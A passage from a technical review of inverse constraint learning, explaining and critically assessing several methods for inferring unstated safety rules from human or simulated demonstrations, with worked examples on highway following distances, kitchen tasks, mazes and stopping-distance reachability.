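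Gaurav and colleagues prove that this ends with a policy that behaves exactly like the demonstrator. They assume that there are finitely many policies, that rewards are never negative, and that no other policy earns exactly what the demonstrator earns. The key step is a particular choice of cost:

c(s, a) = β × r(s, a) / J(demonstrator, r)

Under this cost, the demonstrator's total is exactly β. Any policy that earns more reward than the demonstrator has a total above β, so step 2 can rule out every policy on the list as long as they all earn more reward.

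The proof also shows that a rule can meet the guarantee without being the one the demonstrators followed. The cost used in the proof is the reward on a different scale, so the rule is to earn no more reward than the demonstrator does. For a driver rewarded for speed, that would mean going no faster on average than the people in the recordings. This rule reproduces their behaviour perfectly but leaves out tailgating, speed limits and anything else they might have had in mind. It would be useless in a car with a different task. Gaurav and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not find the true constraint.

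Their working version gives up the guarantee to make the calculation easier. In step 2 it uses a weighted average over the listed policies instead of the cheapest one, and it minimises

−J(average policy, c) + λ × max(0, J(demonstrator, c) − β)

with λ = 15, so that breaking the demonstrator's limit is expensive. It also gives little weight to trajectories that resemble the demonstrations, because otherwise training would try to raise and lower the cost of the same steps. On four small simulated tasks with known rules, the mean squared error of the learned constraint was between 0.02 and 0.08, against 0.11 to 0.27 for Malik and colleagues' method. Gaurav and colleagues allow that the older method may have needed more tuning.

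Someone still has to choose β, and the choice matters because the network's costs can't exceed 1 per step. If costs had no limit, doubling the costs and β together would leave the rule unchanged, so any β would do. When Gaurav and colleagues raised β from 0.99 to 5.99 on two small grids, the learner put high costs on more cells and made larger errors. For real drivers, there is no true cost map to check for such errors.

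### What real drivers' recordings gave

Unlike the benchmark, Gaurav and colleagues' own highway test used the recorded drivers as demonstrators. They took about 100 trajectories from one highD scenario and gave the constraint network two inputs, the car's speed and its centre-to-centre distance from the car in front. The learner had to find which combinations the drivers avoided.

Under all three methods, the required gap grew with speed. At 20 m/s it was roughly 60 to 80 metres. Near 40 m/s, the new method gave 125 to 150 metres, and the two older ones gave 160 to 180. The new method also assigned high penalties to fewer of the situations the drivers had been in. This counts in its favour, since the drivers presumably found those situations acceptable.

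The result is plausible, but it is weak evidence that the learner found a rule. The inferred gaps are one and a half to two times the recommended two seconds, and measuring from centre to centre explains only a few metres of the difference. Traffic could also produce much of the pattern without any rule, because people can drive fast mainly when the road is emptier and the next car is far ahead. The drivers may also have wanted things that the assumed reward leaves out, such as a comfortable ride. The researchers had no true rule to compare against, so they could check only whether the answer fitted the recordings and looked sensible. Roads with posted speed limits would make a better test, because the rule would be known and some real drivers would break it.

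Gaurav and colleagues also used about 1,000 real lane changes from exiD, another collection of German highway recordings. Here the constraint is on how fast a car moves sideways at a given distance from its target lane. Their method found that a car 10 metres away must move towards the lane at 1 m/s or more, while a car 2.5 metres away may move in either direction. Neither of the older methods found a reasonable constraint.

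But the researchers kept only recordings in which a car completed a single lane change with no other vehicle in the way, so a driver who steered away from the target lane and stayed away would not appear in the data. Drivers who want to reach a lane also have little reason to steer away from it. The clearest pattern in the result could therefore come from how the recordings were selected and what the drivers were trying to do, rather than from a rule.

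### How many drives are enough

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets the user choose a confidence level. At 90%, the method aims to produce a constraint that has a 90% chance of being at least as strict as the true one. For following distance, this would be a gap with a 90% chance of being at least as long as the true minimum.

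The learner treats the permissibility of a manoeuvre as an unknown fraction φ, such as the share of people who would call it safe. It describes its uncertainty about φ with a Beta distribution, whose two parameters work like counts of evidence for and against. A network compares the manoeuvre with every demonstration and adds to the counts. The learner then uses the value that φ exceeds with 90% probability, whereas earlier methods used the average.

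The difference is largest when there is little data. The table shows a simple version in which each similar demonstration counts as one full piece of evidence that a manoeuvre is permitted, and there is no evidence against it.

| Similar demonstrations | Average estimate of φ | Value used at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

A manoeuvre that nobody demonstrated starts out almost forbidden, and the constraint loosens as similar demonstrations come in. The user can check whether there are enough demonstrations by setting a target reward. If a policy trained under the constraint falls short of the target, the constraint is too strict and the user collects more demonstrations. On Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, the policy's reward at 80% confidence rose as the number of demonstrations increased from 100 to 200 to 300, and the violation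 rate ended below 20% each time. With 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence level from 30% to 50%, 70% and 90% reduced both violations and reward.

The confidence level is only the confidence that the learned constraint is at least as strict as the true rule. A constraint that forbids everything would therefore pass at 100%, and 90% confidence doesn't mean that any particular ban has a 90% chance of being real. When a manoeuvre is missing from the recordings, the method doesn't distinguish between drivers avoiding it and never needing it. That is sensible for a car that should stay on the safe side, but it doesn't help someone trying to find out what the rule is.

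Subramanian and colleagues check the confidence level against the violation rate, expecting fewer than 30% of runs to contain a violation at 70% confidence. But the chance of learning a wrong limit is different from the share of runs that break the true one. If a learned speed limit is slightly too high, a car that drives right up to it could break the true limit on every run, even if the learner had only a 30% chance of making that mistake. The violation rate also stayed above 30% for one of the five simulated robots, a cart balancing a pole.

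On the highway, with the confidence set at 70%, the method had fewer violations and more reward than the four methods in the benchmark. Subramanian and colleagues describe the demonstrations as human driving, but they prepared the data as Liu and colleagues did, whose demonstrations came from the trained simulated driver. The result is evidence about how the method handles limited data, not about people.

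### Caution and bad luck

Drivers leave extra room in case something goes wrong. A learner that ignores this may treat the extra room as forbidden, which is probably why Scobee and Sastry's algorithm marked three free cells beside an obstacle as forbidden. Xu and Liu (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, try to separate uncertainty due to chance events on the road from uncertainty due to having too few recordings.

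To handle chance events, Xu and Liu change how the simulated driver weighs costs. They can limit the average cost over the worst outcomes, for example the worst quarter, instead of the average over all outcomes. Suppose a manoeuvre has a cost of 0 98% of the time and 10 the other 2%. Its overall average cost is 0.2, but the average over the worst quarter, which includes all the bad outcomes, is 0.02 × 10 / 0.25 = 0.8. With a limit of 0.5, a driver who limits the overall average would accept the manoeuvre, while a cautious driver, who limits the worst-quarter average, would refuse it. If the learner models demonstrators as cautious, it can explain why they avoid the manoeuvre without inferring a rule against it. In a grid with known forbidden cells, a policy trained this way kept further from them than a standard one did. Xu and Liu found that it was sometimes too cautious to earn much reward.

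To handle missing data, they train a second model to generate new trajectories that resemble the demonstrations, and they count these as permitted. In one grid, this removed several false bans on cells that no demonstrator had visited. But the generator has no information about the rules beyond what the recordings contain, so if it fills a gap that exists because of one of them, the learner will count forbidden states as permitted.

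Xu and Liu tested the whole method on three grids in which 1% of actions were random. It broke the rules in 13%, 9% and 34% of runs, compared with 53%, 33% and 63% for Malik and colleagues' method. In the benchmark's highway test, which used the speed rule and added random noise to the car's controls, it earned the highest reward of the methods compared and kept violations low. Xu and Liu, too, describe this task as learning from human drivers, although the test comes from Liu and colleagues' benchmark.

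### When someone has removed the violations

Liu and colleagues discarded runs that broke a rule, which makes the rule look better obeyed than it was. This does little harm in the benchmark, because the simulated driver was trained under the same rule. In real recordings, the drivers may not have been following the rule used to discard runs.

In an appendix, Scobee and Sastry work out what such a selection does to the data. Let π(a) be the true chance that a driver takes action a in some situation, and let q(a) be the chance that the action leads to a violation. After the editor has removed the violations, the recordings show action a with frequency

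π(a)(1 − q(a)) / sum over all actions a′ of π(a′)(1 − q(a′))

and the chances of the remaining outcomes of a are all divided by 1 − q(a), so that they add up to 1 again.

Suppose half of all drivers squeeze into a gap and half wait. Squeezing in brings the car within 20 metres of another one 40% of the time, and waiting never does. In the edited recordings, which leave out those close approaches, drivers squeeze in 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 37.5% of the time and never come within 20 metres of another car.

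If the learner can calculate q from a model of the dynamics, it can undo the distortion. Dividing the observed 37.5% by 0.6 and the observed 62.5% by 1 gives 62.5% for both, so drivers choose each action equally often. But calculating q requires knowing what the editor counted as a violation, which may be the rule the learner is trying to infer. The learner can test candidate rules by comparing the recordings they predict with the real ones, though several rules may fit.

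The formula also accounts only for the next step, whereas an editor who discards whole drives removes choices that led to a violation ten seconds later. An exact correction would weight each action by the probability that the rest of the drive contains no violation. Calculating that probability requires a model of everything the driver might do next.

A count of the discarded drives would help more than either correction. Suppose a learner receives 100 clean drives and expects 30% of drives to break the 20-metre rule if nobody cares about it. If the editor discarded 43 others for breaking it, about 30% of all the drives broke the rule, as the learner would expect if nobody cared about it. If the editor discarded only one, the drivers were almost certainly keeping their distance for some reason. The 100 clean drives could look the same in both cases.

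## Many tasks, one set of rules: telling prohibition from lack of opportunity

Kim and colleagues point out that someone who asks a friend to make toast or wash up doesn't expect broken plates, even without stating a rule. Recordings of people making toast will show nobody breaking plates, opening the oven or standing on the worktop. A learner with only these recordings can't easily tell which of these acts are forbidden.

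Recordings of other tasks can help. The table shows what the learner might see in three of them.

| Act | Making toast | Clearing the table | Baking a cake | What the learner can infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the oven | Never, no reason to | Never, no reason to | Often | Permitted |
| Breaking plates | Never, little reason to | Never, though it would save time | Never, little reason to | Probably forbidden |
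| Standing on the worktop | Never, no reason to | Never, no reason to | Never, no reason to | Almost nothing |

Suppose that people who didn't mind breakages would break a plate 1% of the time when making toast and half the time when clearing the table, because tipping all the plates into the sink is quicker than stacking them. By the formula from the lawn example, ten recordings of toast-making without a breakage multiply the odds of a rule against breaking plates by only 1.1, while ten such recordings of table-clearing multiply them by 1,024.

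A new task can help by showing people doing something they had no reason to do before, which removes a false ban, or by giving them a reason to do something they still don't do, which suggests a real ban. A task that does neither adds nothing, however many recordings there are. None of the three tasks gives anyone a reason to stand on the worktop, so we can't tell whether that is banned, just as we can't tell whether breaking the vase is banned when it lies off the person's path.

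This reasoning assumes that the same rules hold in every task. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* describes a simple case, in which a robot travels between different pairs of points and always has to avoid the same tree. In a kitchen, the rules can depend on the task. People break eggs when baking, so a learner that pools all the recordings may conclude that a robot is also allowed to break them when clearing the table.

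### A game between policies and a constraint

Kim and colleagues set up the inference as a game. One side consists of policies, one for each task, that try to earn as much reward as they can. The other side chooses a single constraint that applies to all of them. The learner knows the reward for each task and repeats two steps:

1. For each task, train a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current constraint.
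2. Choose the constraint that costs these policies the most, compared with what it costs the demonstrators.

In the kitchen, the first policy for clearing the table might tip the plates into the sink. The demonstrators never do this, so the next constraint penalises breaking plates. The next policy might put the plates away wet, and if the demonstrators always dry them, the constraint changes to penalise that too. The learner compares the demonstrators with the policies from all the rounds so far, so that each new constraint still penalises the earlier mistakes.

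With r<sub>i</sub> for the reward in task i, the quantity at stake is

sum over tasks i of: J(demonstrator i, r<sub>i</sub> − λ<sub>i</sub>c) − J(π<sub>i</sub>, r<sub>i</sub> − λ<sub>i</sub>c)

This is the expression from Malik and colleagues' training, summed over the tasks. The tasks share the cost function c, but each has its own policy π<sub>i</sub> and multiplier λ<sub>i</sub>.

Sharing c across tasks makes it harder for the learner to forbid everything it hasn't seen. If all its recordings show people making toast, it can penalise opening the oven without penalising anything the demonstrators did. Once the recordings include baking, that penalty also applies to the bakers, so it no longer separates the demonstrators from the learner's policies.

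Kim and colleagues prove a guarantee for the single-task game, provided the true constraint is among the candidates. After enough rounds, at least one of the learned constraints leads to a policy that gets at least as much reward as the demonstrators and violates the true constraint barely more than they do. The demonstrators don't have to be optimal. But the guarantee covers only the policy's behavior on that task, so the learned constraint may still differ from the true one wherever neither the demonstrators nor the policy goes.

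### Ten goals in a maze

The first experiments used one task each, with a simulated four-legged ant that earned reward for moving forward. One rule limited its speed to 0.75, and the other kept it on one side of a sloping line. The learner received 20 demonstrations of each rule, along with the information that the constraint was a linear function of speed or of position. Over ten rounds, the error in the learned constraint fell from 0.249 to 0.006 for speed and from 0.052 to 0.000 for position. The trained ants earned more reward than the demonstrators and broke the position rule less, but they broke the speed rule slightly more.

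Kim and colleagues also tried demonstrators whose controls contained random noise. The learner no longer recovered the exact rule, but its ants earned more reward than the noisy demonstrators and were about as safe.

For comparison, they adapted the 2018 method of Chou and colleagues. They searched over policies instead of sampling whole trajectories, which is impractical for these runs of more than 1,000 steps, and replaced the integer program with a regression. For the speed rule, the adapted method's error of 0.246 was almost the same as their own method's error after one round, so repeating the two steps seems to account for the improvement. The comparison is weaker evidence about the original 2018 method, because they changed both of its main parts.

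In the multi-task experiment, the ant started at one of two places on the left of a maze and had to reach one of ten cells in the right-hand column. Each goal counted as a separate task. The ant could pass through the walls, but the true constraint imposed a penalty of 1 for every step inside one. The learner trained its policies without access to the walls' true locations, which it had to infer.

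With demonstrations for a single goal, the learner invented walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. With all ten goals, it recovered approximately the right maze, and its policies matched the demonstrators' reward and violations after one round. (The map of the walls took longer.)

Kim and colleagues also trained a separate network for each of the ten goals and combined the results by either averaging the costs for each cell or taking the highest. Neither method worked, probably because each network assigns a high cost to most of the cells its own demonstrators didn't visit. If only one of the ten tasks passes through a cell, the other nine networks can raise the average enough to forbid it, and when the highest cost is used, a high cost from any one network is enough. A fairer method would permit a cell if any network permits it, but the reported comparison doesn't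 include this.

The maze is a favourable test because the routes to its ten goals together cover much of it. A planner that divided the maze into a 10-by-10 grid also helped the policies, so the ant didn't have to learn to find its way from scratch. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* later used the multi-task method to learn functions that help a controller avoid unsafe states.

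### How many tasks are enough

Kim and colleagues give a condition under which the demonstrations determine the constraint everywhere. A policy can be described by how much time it spends on each state-action pair. With |S| states and |A| actions, each policy is then a point in a space with |S| × |A| dimensions, and the constraint is a flat surface that separates permitted policies from forbidden ones.

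The lemma requires |S| × |A| distinct optimal policies, none of which is a mixture of the others, just as fixing a plane requires three points that don't lie on one line. Each policy must also lie on the constraint surface, so a demonstrator helps locate the surface only if they use up everything the constraint allows and would earn more reward without it.

The condition requires far more policies than anyone is likely to have. If the maze is treated as a 10-by-10 grid with four moves, it has 400 state-action pairs and so requires 400 policies, but the experiment had ten goals. A real kitchen has a practically unlimited number of states. Kim and colleagues consider full recovery too strong a goal, since a robot needs to know the rules only where its tasks might take it.

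They therefore prove a second result, for tasks drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Given enough of them, the learner's policies will on average be nearly as safe and earn nearly as much as the demonstrators on new tasks from the same distribution. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate constraints, and the learner must estimate the difference between its policies and the demonstrators on each one to within a tenth of the largest possible difference. By the formula in their proof, it needs about 530 tasks for 95% confidence. With a million candidates it needs about 880, because the number of tasks grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

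These are worst-case figures, and ten tasks were enough in the maze. The more important limit is that the guarantee holds only on average, so a robot could be safe on nearly every task and still do something forbidden on a rare one. The result also doesn't cover tasks of a new kind, so recordings of cooking and washing up wouldn't support any guarantee about moving the fridge.

### What people hide when a rule holds them back

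When demonstrators stop at a rule's limit, their behavior shows where the limit is but not how much they wanted to go further. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the reverse problem, in which the constraint is known and the reward is unknown.

One of their examples has two actions, which could be skipping dessert and having it. The true rewards are 0 and 2, and a rule allows dessert on at most three days in four. Without the rule, a noisily rational person would have dessert on 88% of days, so with it they have dessert on exactly 75%. A learner that ignores the rule would infer a reward difference of 1.1 instead of 2, and would predict that the person will still have dessert on 75% of days after the rule is lifted. A learner that knows about the rule can infer only that the difference is at least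 1.1, because anyone with a difference that large would have dessert on 75% of days under the rule.

Even without a rule, behaviour doesn't fully determine a reward. For example, if a learner adds 1 point for entering a room and subtracts 1 for leaving it, the total for any trip that starts and ends outside stays the same (ignoring the lower weight on later rewards). Researchers call such changes potential shaping. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that for a noisily rational demonstrator, potential shaping is the only ambiguity when no constraint limits the demonstrator's behaviour, and that an active constraint adds more ambiguity.

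The ambiguity matters only when the robot's environment or limits change. Predictions provably carry over to slightly different dynamics and to any new limit only if the learner has found the true reward up to a constant. If the learner considers every possible reward, it can't identify the reward this precisely in any environment with more than one state. It can if the reward depends on a short list of features that can't reproduce potential shaping or the safety costs.

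Somebody collecting demonstrations to learn both the reward and the constraint would therefore want some from people who are free of the rule or far from its limit, to learn what they want, and some from people who come up against the limit, to learn where it is. Kim and colleagues avoid having to learn the reward by assuming that the learner already knows it for each task.

### Permitting only mixtures of what people did

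That assumption is hard to meet for recorded traffic, because nobody knows how much of a hurry each driver was in. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, by David Lindner and colleagues, introduces CoCoRL, a method that doesn't require knowing the rewards. It assumes that all the demonstrations are safe and that the hidden costs are weighted sums of known features.

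Suppose the only two features are the share of time a car spends speeding and the share it spends too close to another car. Driver A speeds 20% of the time and never gets too close. Driver B never speeds but is too close 20% of the time. Driver C does neither. On a chart with one feature on each axis, the three drivers are the corners of a triangle. The triangle is their convex hull, and CoCoRL permits any policy inside it.

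Suppose a car speeds 10% of the time and is too close 8% of the time. Driving like A on 50% of days, like B on 40% and like C on 10% would produce the same figures. The cost of this mixture is the weighted average of the three drivers' costs, each of which is within the limit, so the mixture is too. Since costs depend only on the two features, any other way of driving with these figures is also safe. This proves safety without requiring the drivers to be optimal.

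A car that does each thing 15% of the time lies outside the triangle. It would be permitted if the true rule were a separate 20% limit on each feature. But all three drivers also obey another possible rule, that the two shares can't add up to more than 20%, which would forbid this car. Lindner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no region larger than the convex hull can be guaranteed safe.

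The same logic can sometimes prove that a policy is forbidden. The proof only works if each driver is optimal for a reward that depends on the two features, and prefers their own driving to at least one of the other recorded styles. We now add a driver D, who does each thing 20% of the time.

| Speeding | Too close | With drivers A, B and C | With driver D as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | Safe | Safe |
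| 15% | 15% | Undecided | Safe |
| 25% | 25% | Undecided | Forbidden |
| 30% | 10% | Undecided | Undecided |

Driver D must like at least one of the two things and dislike neither, since otherwise D would have driven like A, B or C. Doing more of both would therefore have suited D better, so a rule must prevent it. The last row stays undecided even though nobody sped more than 20% of the time, because D may have cared only about following closely. If the learner knew that D cared only about speed, it could rule out the last row too. Without knowing the drivers' rewards, the learner can't tell whether they stopped at 20% because of a rule or because they didn't want to speed more.

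CoCoRL can be safe without distinguishing prohibition from lack of opportunity, because it avoids policies whose safety is undecided as well as forbidden ones. This caution loses reward until someone demonstrates more. If the demonstrators are optimal and have varied enough goals, the loss shrinks to zero as demonstrations accumulate. The number of demonstrations needed depends on how many corners the true safe region has, which can grow quickly with the number of features.

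### Driving straight after watching turns

Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL in a driving simulator at a four-way junction. The true rules limited speeding to 20% of steps, driving too close to another car to 20%, leaving the road to 10% and being in a collision to 5%. The demonstrations came from simulated drivers with different goals and preferences. In one test, these drivers only turned left or right, and the learner then had to drive straight on.

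CoCoRL's cars stayed safe throughout, and with about 200 demonstrations they also earned high reward. When the training procedure couldn't find a policy inside the permitted region, the car stood still before the junction, which was safe but earned no reward. Cars trained by inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes but broke the speed and distance rules, especially when the goal changed. CoCoRL's cars also stayed safe when they learned from demonstrations among cautious drivers and then had to drive among aggressive ones.

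Kim and colleagues object that CoCoRL makes the learner replay what demonstrators have already done, so it can't generalise meaningfully and may do very badly on a new task. The junction test is evidence against the strongest form of this objection, since the car drove straight on though no demonstrator had. It could do this because CoCoRL mixes features, and the four features it used were all bad events. Driving straight on involves no more of these than turning does.

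But the researchers had chosen those features. The simulator also recorded which way each car went, and if the learner had included that, every demonstration would have had a value of zero for going straight, so the convex hull would have excluded going straight. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that using all the features would require more varied demonstrations. In their grid experiments, the features were the state-action pairs themselves. There the objection is right, because as long as the dynamics stayed the same, CoCoRL did exactly as well as a program that stored the demonstrated policies and picked the best one for each new goal. CoCoRL needs someone to specify which differences between tasks are harmless, while Kim and colleagues' learner needs to be given the rewards and the kind of constraint to look for.

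### Can one penalty serve several tasks?

Lindner and colleagues also prove two results against learning a penalty in place of a constraint. Both proofs use a single state and two actions, such as drawing water from one well or the other. Each well may be used at most half the time, so the only permitted policy is to use each exactly half the time.

The first result is that inverse reinforcement learning can be unsafe. The demonstrator alternates between the wells, which is optimal only under rewards that value both wells equally. But under those rewards, using the first well every day is also optimal, even though it breaks the rule.

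For the second result, consider two households that must both alternate between two wells. The first household values the wells equally, and the second household values the second well 1 point more than the first well. A shared penalty makes alternating optimal for the first household only if it is the same for both wells. But with equal penalties, the second household does better by using its preferred well every day. No single penalty therefore makes alternating optimal for both households, even when the learner knows what each one wants.

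Kim and colleagues reply that this doesn't apply to their method, because it scales the penalty separately for each task. In the example, the learner can put a penalty of 1 on the second well and multiply it by 0 for the first household and by 1 for the second, which makes both households indifferent between the wells. The first problem remains, since an indifferent household might still use one well every day. In principle, their training procedure solves this by returning a mixture of all the policies it went through, so the result can alternate between wells even though no single policy does.

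The reply works for those two households but wouldn't work for a third that preferred the first well. That household would need a penalty on the first well, and multiplying a penalty on the second well by a positive number can't provide one. The example has two limits, one for each well, so it needs two cost functions, but Kim and colleagues assume only one. Scaling therefore answers the objection when there is one hidden limit, but not always when there are several.

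### When the learner doesn't know who wanted what

In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the learner knows which task each recording belongs to. Multi-Objective Constraint Inference, the 2026 method that Shah and colleagues tested on walkers who like grass or rocks, gets a shuffled pile. It works out the probability that a given walk came from type k as

(share of type k × probability of the walk for type k) / (sum of the same product over all types)

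and uses these probabilities as weights when it fits each type's reward.

Differing tastes help for the same reason as differing tasks. Suppose that without a rule, 2% of grass-lovers and 40% of rock-lovers would cross a certain cell, and that ten walkers of each type all avoid it. The grass-lovers' walks multiply the odds of a rule by 1.2 and the rock-lovers' by 165, for a combined factor of about 200. A learner that treats all 20 as average walkers, each with a 21% chance of crossing, gets a factor of about 110. Nearly all the evidence comes from the rock-lovers, who had a reason to cross, but the learner reaches much the same conclusion without identifying them. This may be one reason why modelling the two types separately improved the results so little.

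Over 50 runs with two types of walker, an average of 87% of the cells the method marked as forbidden were actually forbidden, and it found 95.5% of the forbidden cells. When Shah and colleagues enlarged the grid from 25 to 100 cells but kept the number of walks at 20, the share of permitted cells that the method wrongly marked rose slightly. All the walkers had the same start and goal, in opposite corners. Their tastes led them along different routes, but nobody had a reason to visit the other two corners, and one of the cells wrongly marked as forbidden was in the top right. Giving the walkers different destinations would probably help more than adding walkers with other tastes.

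The method also requires someone to specify the number of types. If that number is too low, the method fits a single distorted reward to two kinds of behaviour.

Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, try to learn a transferable constraint from a single task whose reward is unknown. Their learner first infers one overall reward from the demonstrations. It then finds a task reward that explains as much of the behaviour as possible using only features the researchers have marked as relevant to the task, and treats whatever is left over as the constraint.

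One test used 32 demonstrations of a simulated robot carrying an object on a tray without letting it tilt by more than 15 degrees. The task features were only the positions of the tray and the goal, so the learner had to attribute any avoidance of tilting to the constraint. Jang and colleagues then tried new objects and new start and goal positions, and ran similar tests on wiping a surface and following a wall. Across these tests, their method's success rates were up to 72% higher than those of the next best method.

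This replaces evidence from several tasks with a judgement about which features belong to the task. It works well if that judgement is right and the demonstrators care about nothing else. A demonstrator who carries trays slowly out of habit would leave a preference for slowness in the remainder, and the learner would apply it as a rule in the next task.

### Choosing the next demonstration

Ten tasks chosen at random may all miss the same part of a room. If the learner can request demonstrations, it can choose tasks that give people a reason to enter areas it is uncertain about. On the lawn, that would mean asking someone to walk from one end of the stepping stones to the other.

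Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, automate this choice. They use the KKT conditions to find the points where each demonstration touches the edge of the forbidden set and to estimate which way the edge faces there. They then fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both an estimate and a measure of uncertainty at every point. From this model, the learner chooses its next request as follows:

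1. Draw several possible constraints that all fit the demonstrations so far.
2. On the edge of each one, find the point where the model is most uncertain.
3. Choose a start and a goal that should make the demonstrator press against the edge at that point.
4. Ask for a demonstration between them, add it to the data and fit the model again.

For step 3, suppose the forbidden set bulges outwards at the chosen point, like the side of a round pond. The learner draws a line parallel to the edge but slightly inside the pond, and puts the start and goal on this line, on dry ground at either side. The direct route would go through the water, so a demonstrator who wants a short route has to bend around the bank and touch it near the chosen point. This may not work if the edge curves inwards, like a bay. In that case, the learner places the start and goal along a line that crosses the edge. The shape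 isn't known in advance, so the learner requests both demonstrations.

Qiu and colleagues compared their method with choosing starts and goals at random, using a simulated wheeled robot, a simulated quadcopter with a 12-dimensional state and a real seven-joint robot arm. Their method learned the constraints more accurately. On the arm, it made fewer errors of both kinds, wrongly forbidding and wrongly permitting. Unlike some earlier methods that choose their own data, it never requires anyone to break the rule.

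The method assumes that demonstrators are locally optimal and that the learner knows what they are trying to minimise. It also needs demonstrators who will perform the tasks they are asked to. A learner can't ask the drivers in a traffic recording to make another trip, but it could use the same calculation to search a large collection for trips that start and end in useful places.

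## A car that cannot turn in time: inability mistaken for prohibition

Even well-chosen tasks can't always reveal why demonstrators never do something. Suppose people drive a car through a forest, and their only rule is not to hit a tree. In the recordings, nobody hits a tree, and nobody is ever two metres from a trunk and heading straight for it at 70 km/h. No rule forbids being in that position, but a driver there can no longer avoid the tree, so drivers who keep the rule never get there. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues prove that recordings of safe driving can't show whether the rule covers only hitting the tree or also positions where a crash is unavoidable. They also prove that an ideal learner will forbid both.

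### Stopping distance

The simplest case is a car driving straight at a wall. If it travels at speed v and can brake at up to b, an emergency stop takes v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the car covers v²/(2b). At 20 m/s (72 km/h) with b = 8 m/s², that is 25 metres, so a car 24 metres from the wall will hit it even under full braking. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a dissertation, uses the same example to explain why distance to an obstacle is a poor measure of safety.

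| Speed | Stopping distance of a car (b = 8 m/s²) | Stopping distance of a truck (b = 4 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 6 m | 13 m |
| 20 m/s | 25 m | 50 m |
| 30 m/s | 56 m | 113 m |

A state consists of the car's distance d from the wall and its speed v. Control engineers call the forbidden set the failure set, and here it contains the states in which the car has reached the wall. The backward reachable tube contains every state from which failure is inevitable. For the braking car, these are the failure set itself and every state with d less than v²/(2b).

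Real vehicles also have to cope with wind and slippery ground. The general definition therefore calls a state safe if some way of driving keeps the car out of the failure set forever, whatever the disturbance does. The tube is everything else. Engineers compute it with a method called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which gives each state a value V(s). This is the closest the car will come to the failure set if the driver does everything to stay away and the disturbance does everything to push the car in. V is negative in the tube. Without wind, the braking car has

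V = d − v²/(2b)

which is the gap left after an emergency stop. At 20 m/s, V is 5 metres if the wall is 30 metres away and −1 if it is 24 metres away.

### Why no recording separates the two sets

Qadri and colleagues prove a lemma about two drivers who want the same thing, one who avoids the failure set and one who avoids the whole tube. The first driver can never enter the tube, because every way of continuing from there ends in failure. The second never enters the failure set, because it is part of the tube. So exactly the same policies are open to both drivers, and the best ones are the same too.

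The argument holds for any reward, so new tasks don't help. Clearing a table gives people a reason to break plates, but no errand gives a driver a reason to be 24 metres from a wall at 20 m/s unless the driver doesn't mind hitting it. In the formula from the lawn example, once the learner knows that drivers won't hit the wall, the expected frequency p of the rest of the tube is zero, so the factor in favour of an additional rule is 1 however many drives the learner observes.

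If there is wind, the lemma requires drivers who guard against the worst gust. A driver who expects ordinary weather may sometimes pass through the tube without consequence.

The learner's method, not the lemma, determines which set it chooses. The 2018 method of Chou and colleagues guarantees that a cell is forbidden only if every set that fits the demonstrations contains it. The true failure set always fits, so the method never guarantees a ban on a state that only leads inevitably to failure. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm also gains little from adding such a ban, provided its map follows the car all the way to the wall. Once it has banned the wall, no remaining trajectory passes through the rest of the tube, so banning that too wouldn't improve the fit. Both methods rely on known dynamics, so this reasoning isn't available to a learner that classifies states by who visits them.

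### What an ideal learner recovers

The theorem is about a classifier of that sort. It assumes that the demonstrator and the learner are both noisily rational, and it needs only one round of training:

1. The learner starts with no constraint and trains a policy for the reward. Since a noisily rational policy gives every trajectory some probability, it visits every state at least occasionally.
2. The learner trains a classifier to tell the states its policy visits from the states the demonstrator visits.
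3. It forbids the states where the classifier's score is infinite.

If ρ(s) is the share of time spent in state s, the best possible classifier has the score

c(s) = log(ρ_learner(s) / ρ_demonstrator(s))

Suppose the learner spends 2% of its time in some state. If the demonstrator spends 1% of its time there, the score is log 2, or about 0.7. If the demonstrator spends 0.01% there, the score is about 5.3, and if the demonstrator never goes there, the score is infinite. The demonstrator never enters the tube, so every state in it gets an infinite score.

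The proof also has to show that no other state does, and for this it assumes that the demonstrator visits every state outside the tube with nonzero probability. The learner in the theorem forbids everything the demonstrator never does, which is the trivial solution Scobee and Sastry warned about. It gives the right answer here only because the assumption rules out rarity, indifference and lack of opportunity as reasons for a state's absence from the demonstrations. Without the assumption, the learned set would be the tube plus every safe state the demonstrator never visited.

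Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that full coverage is hard to guarantee in practice. Even a noisily rational driver may reach some safe state on only one drive in 10,000, and a set of 200 recordings would then miss that state 98% of the time. They suggest using several tasks, which shrinks the false part of the learned set but does not remove the tube.

### An agile car and a less agile one

They tested this with a simulated car that had to get past a circular obstacle of radius 1. Its state was its position and heading. The agile version could raise or lower its forward speed by up to 1.5 from a base of 0.6, and could turn at a rate of up to 1.5. The less agile version had limits of 0.7 on both. A disturbance could push either car at up to 0.6 along each axis.

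These cars change speed instantly, so they have no stopping distance, and the danger comes from the push. The agile car can reverse at 0.9, while the strongest diagonal push is about 0.85, so it can always back away from an obstacle it is facing. The less agile car can reverse at only 0.1. If it is close to the obstacle and facing it, the push can carry it into the obstacle before it has turned around.

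For each version, the researchers trained demonstrators with access to the obstacle's location and collected about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals. They then ran Kim and colleagues' multi-task algorithm for five rounds. For comparison, they computed the true tubes on a grid of eight million cells.

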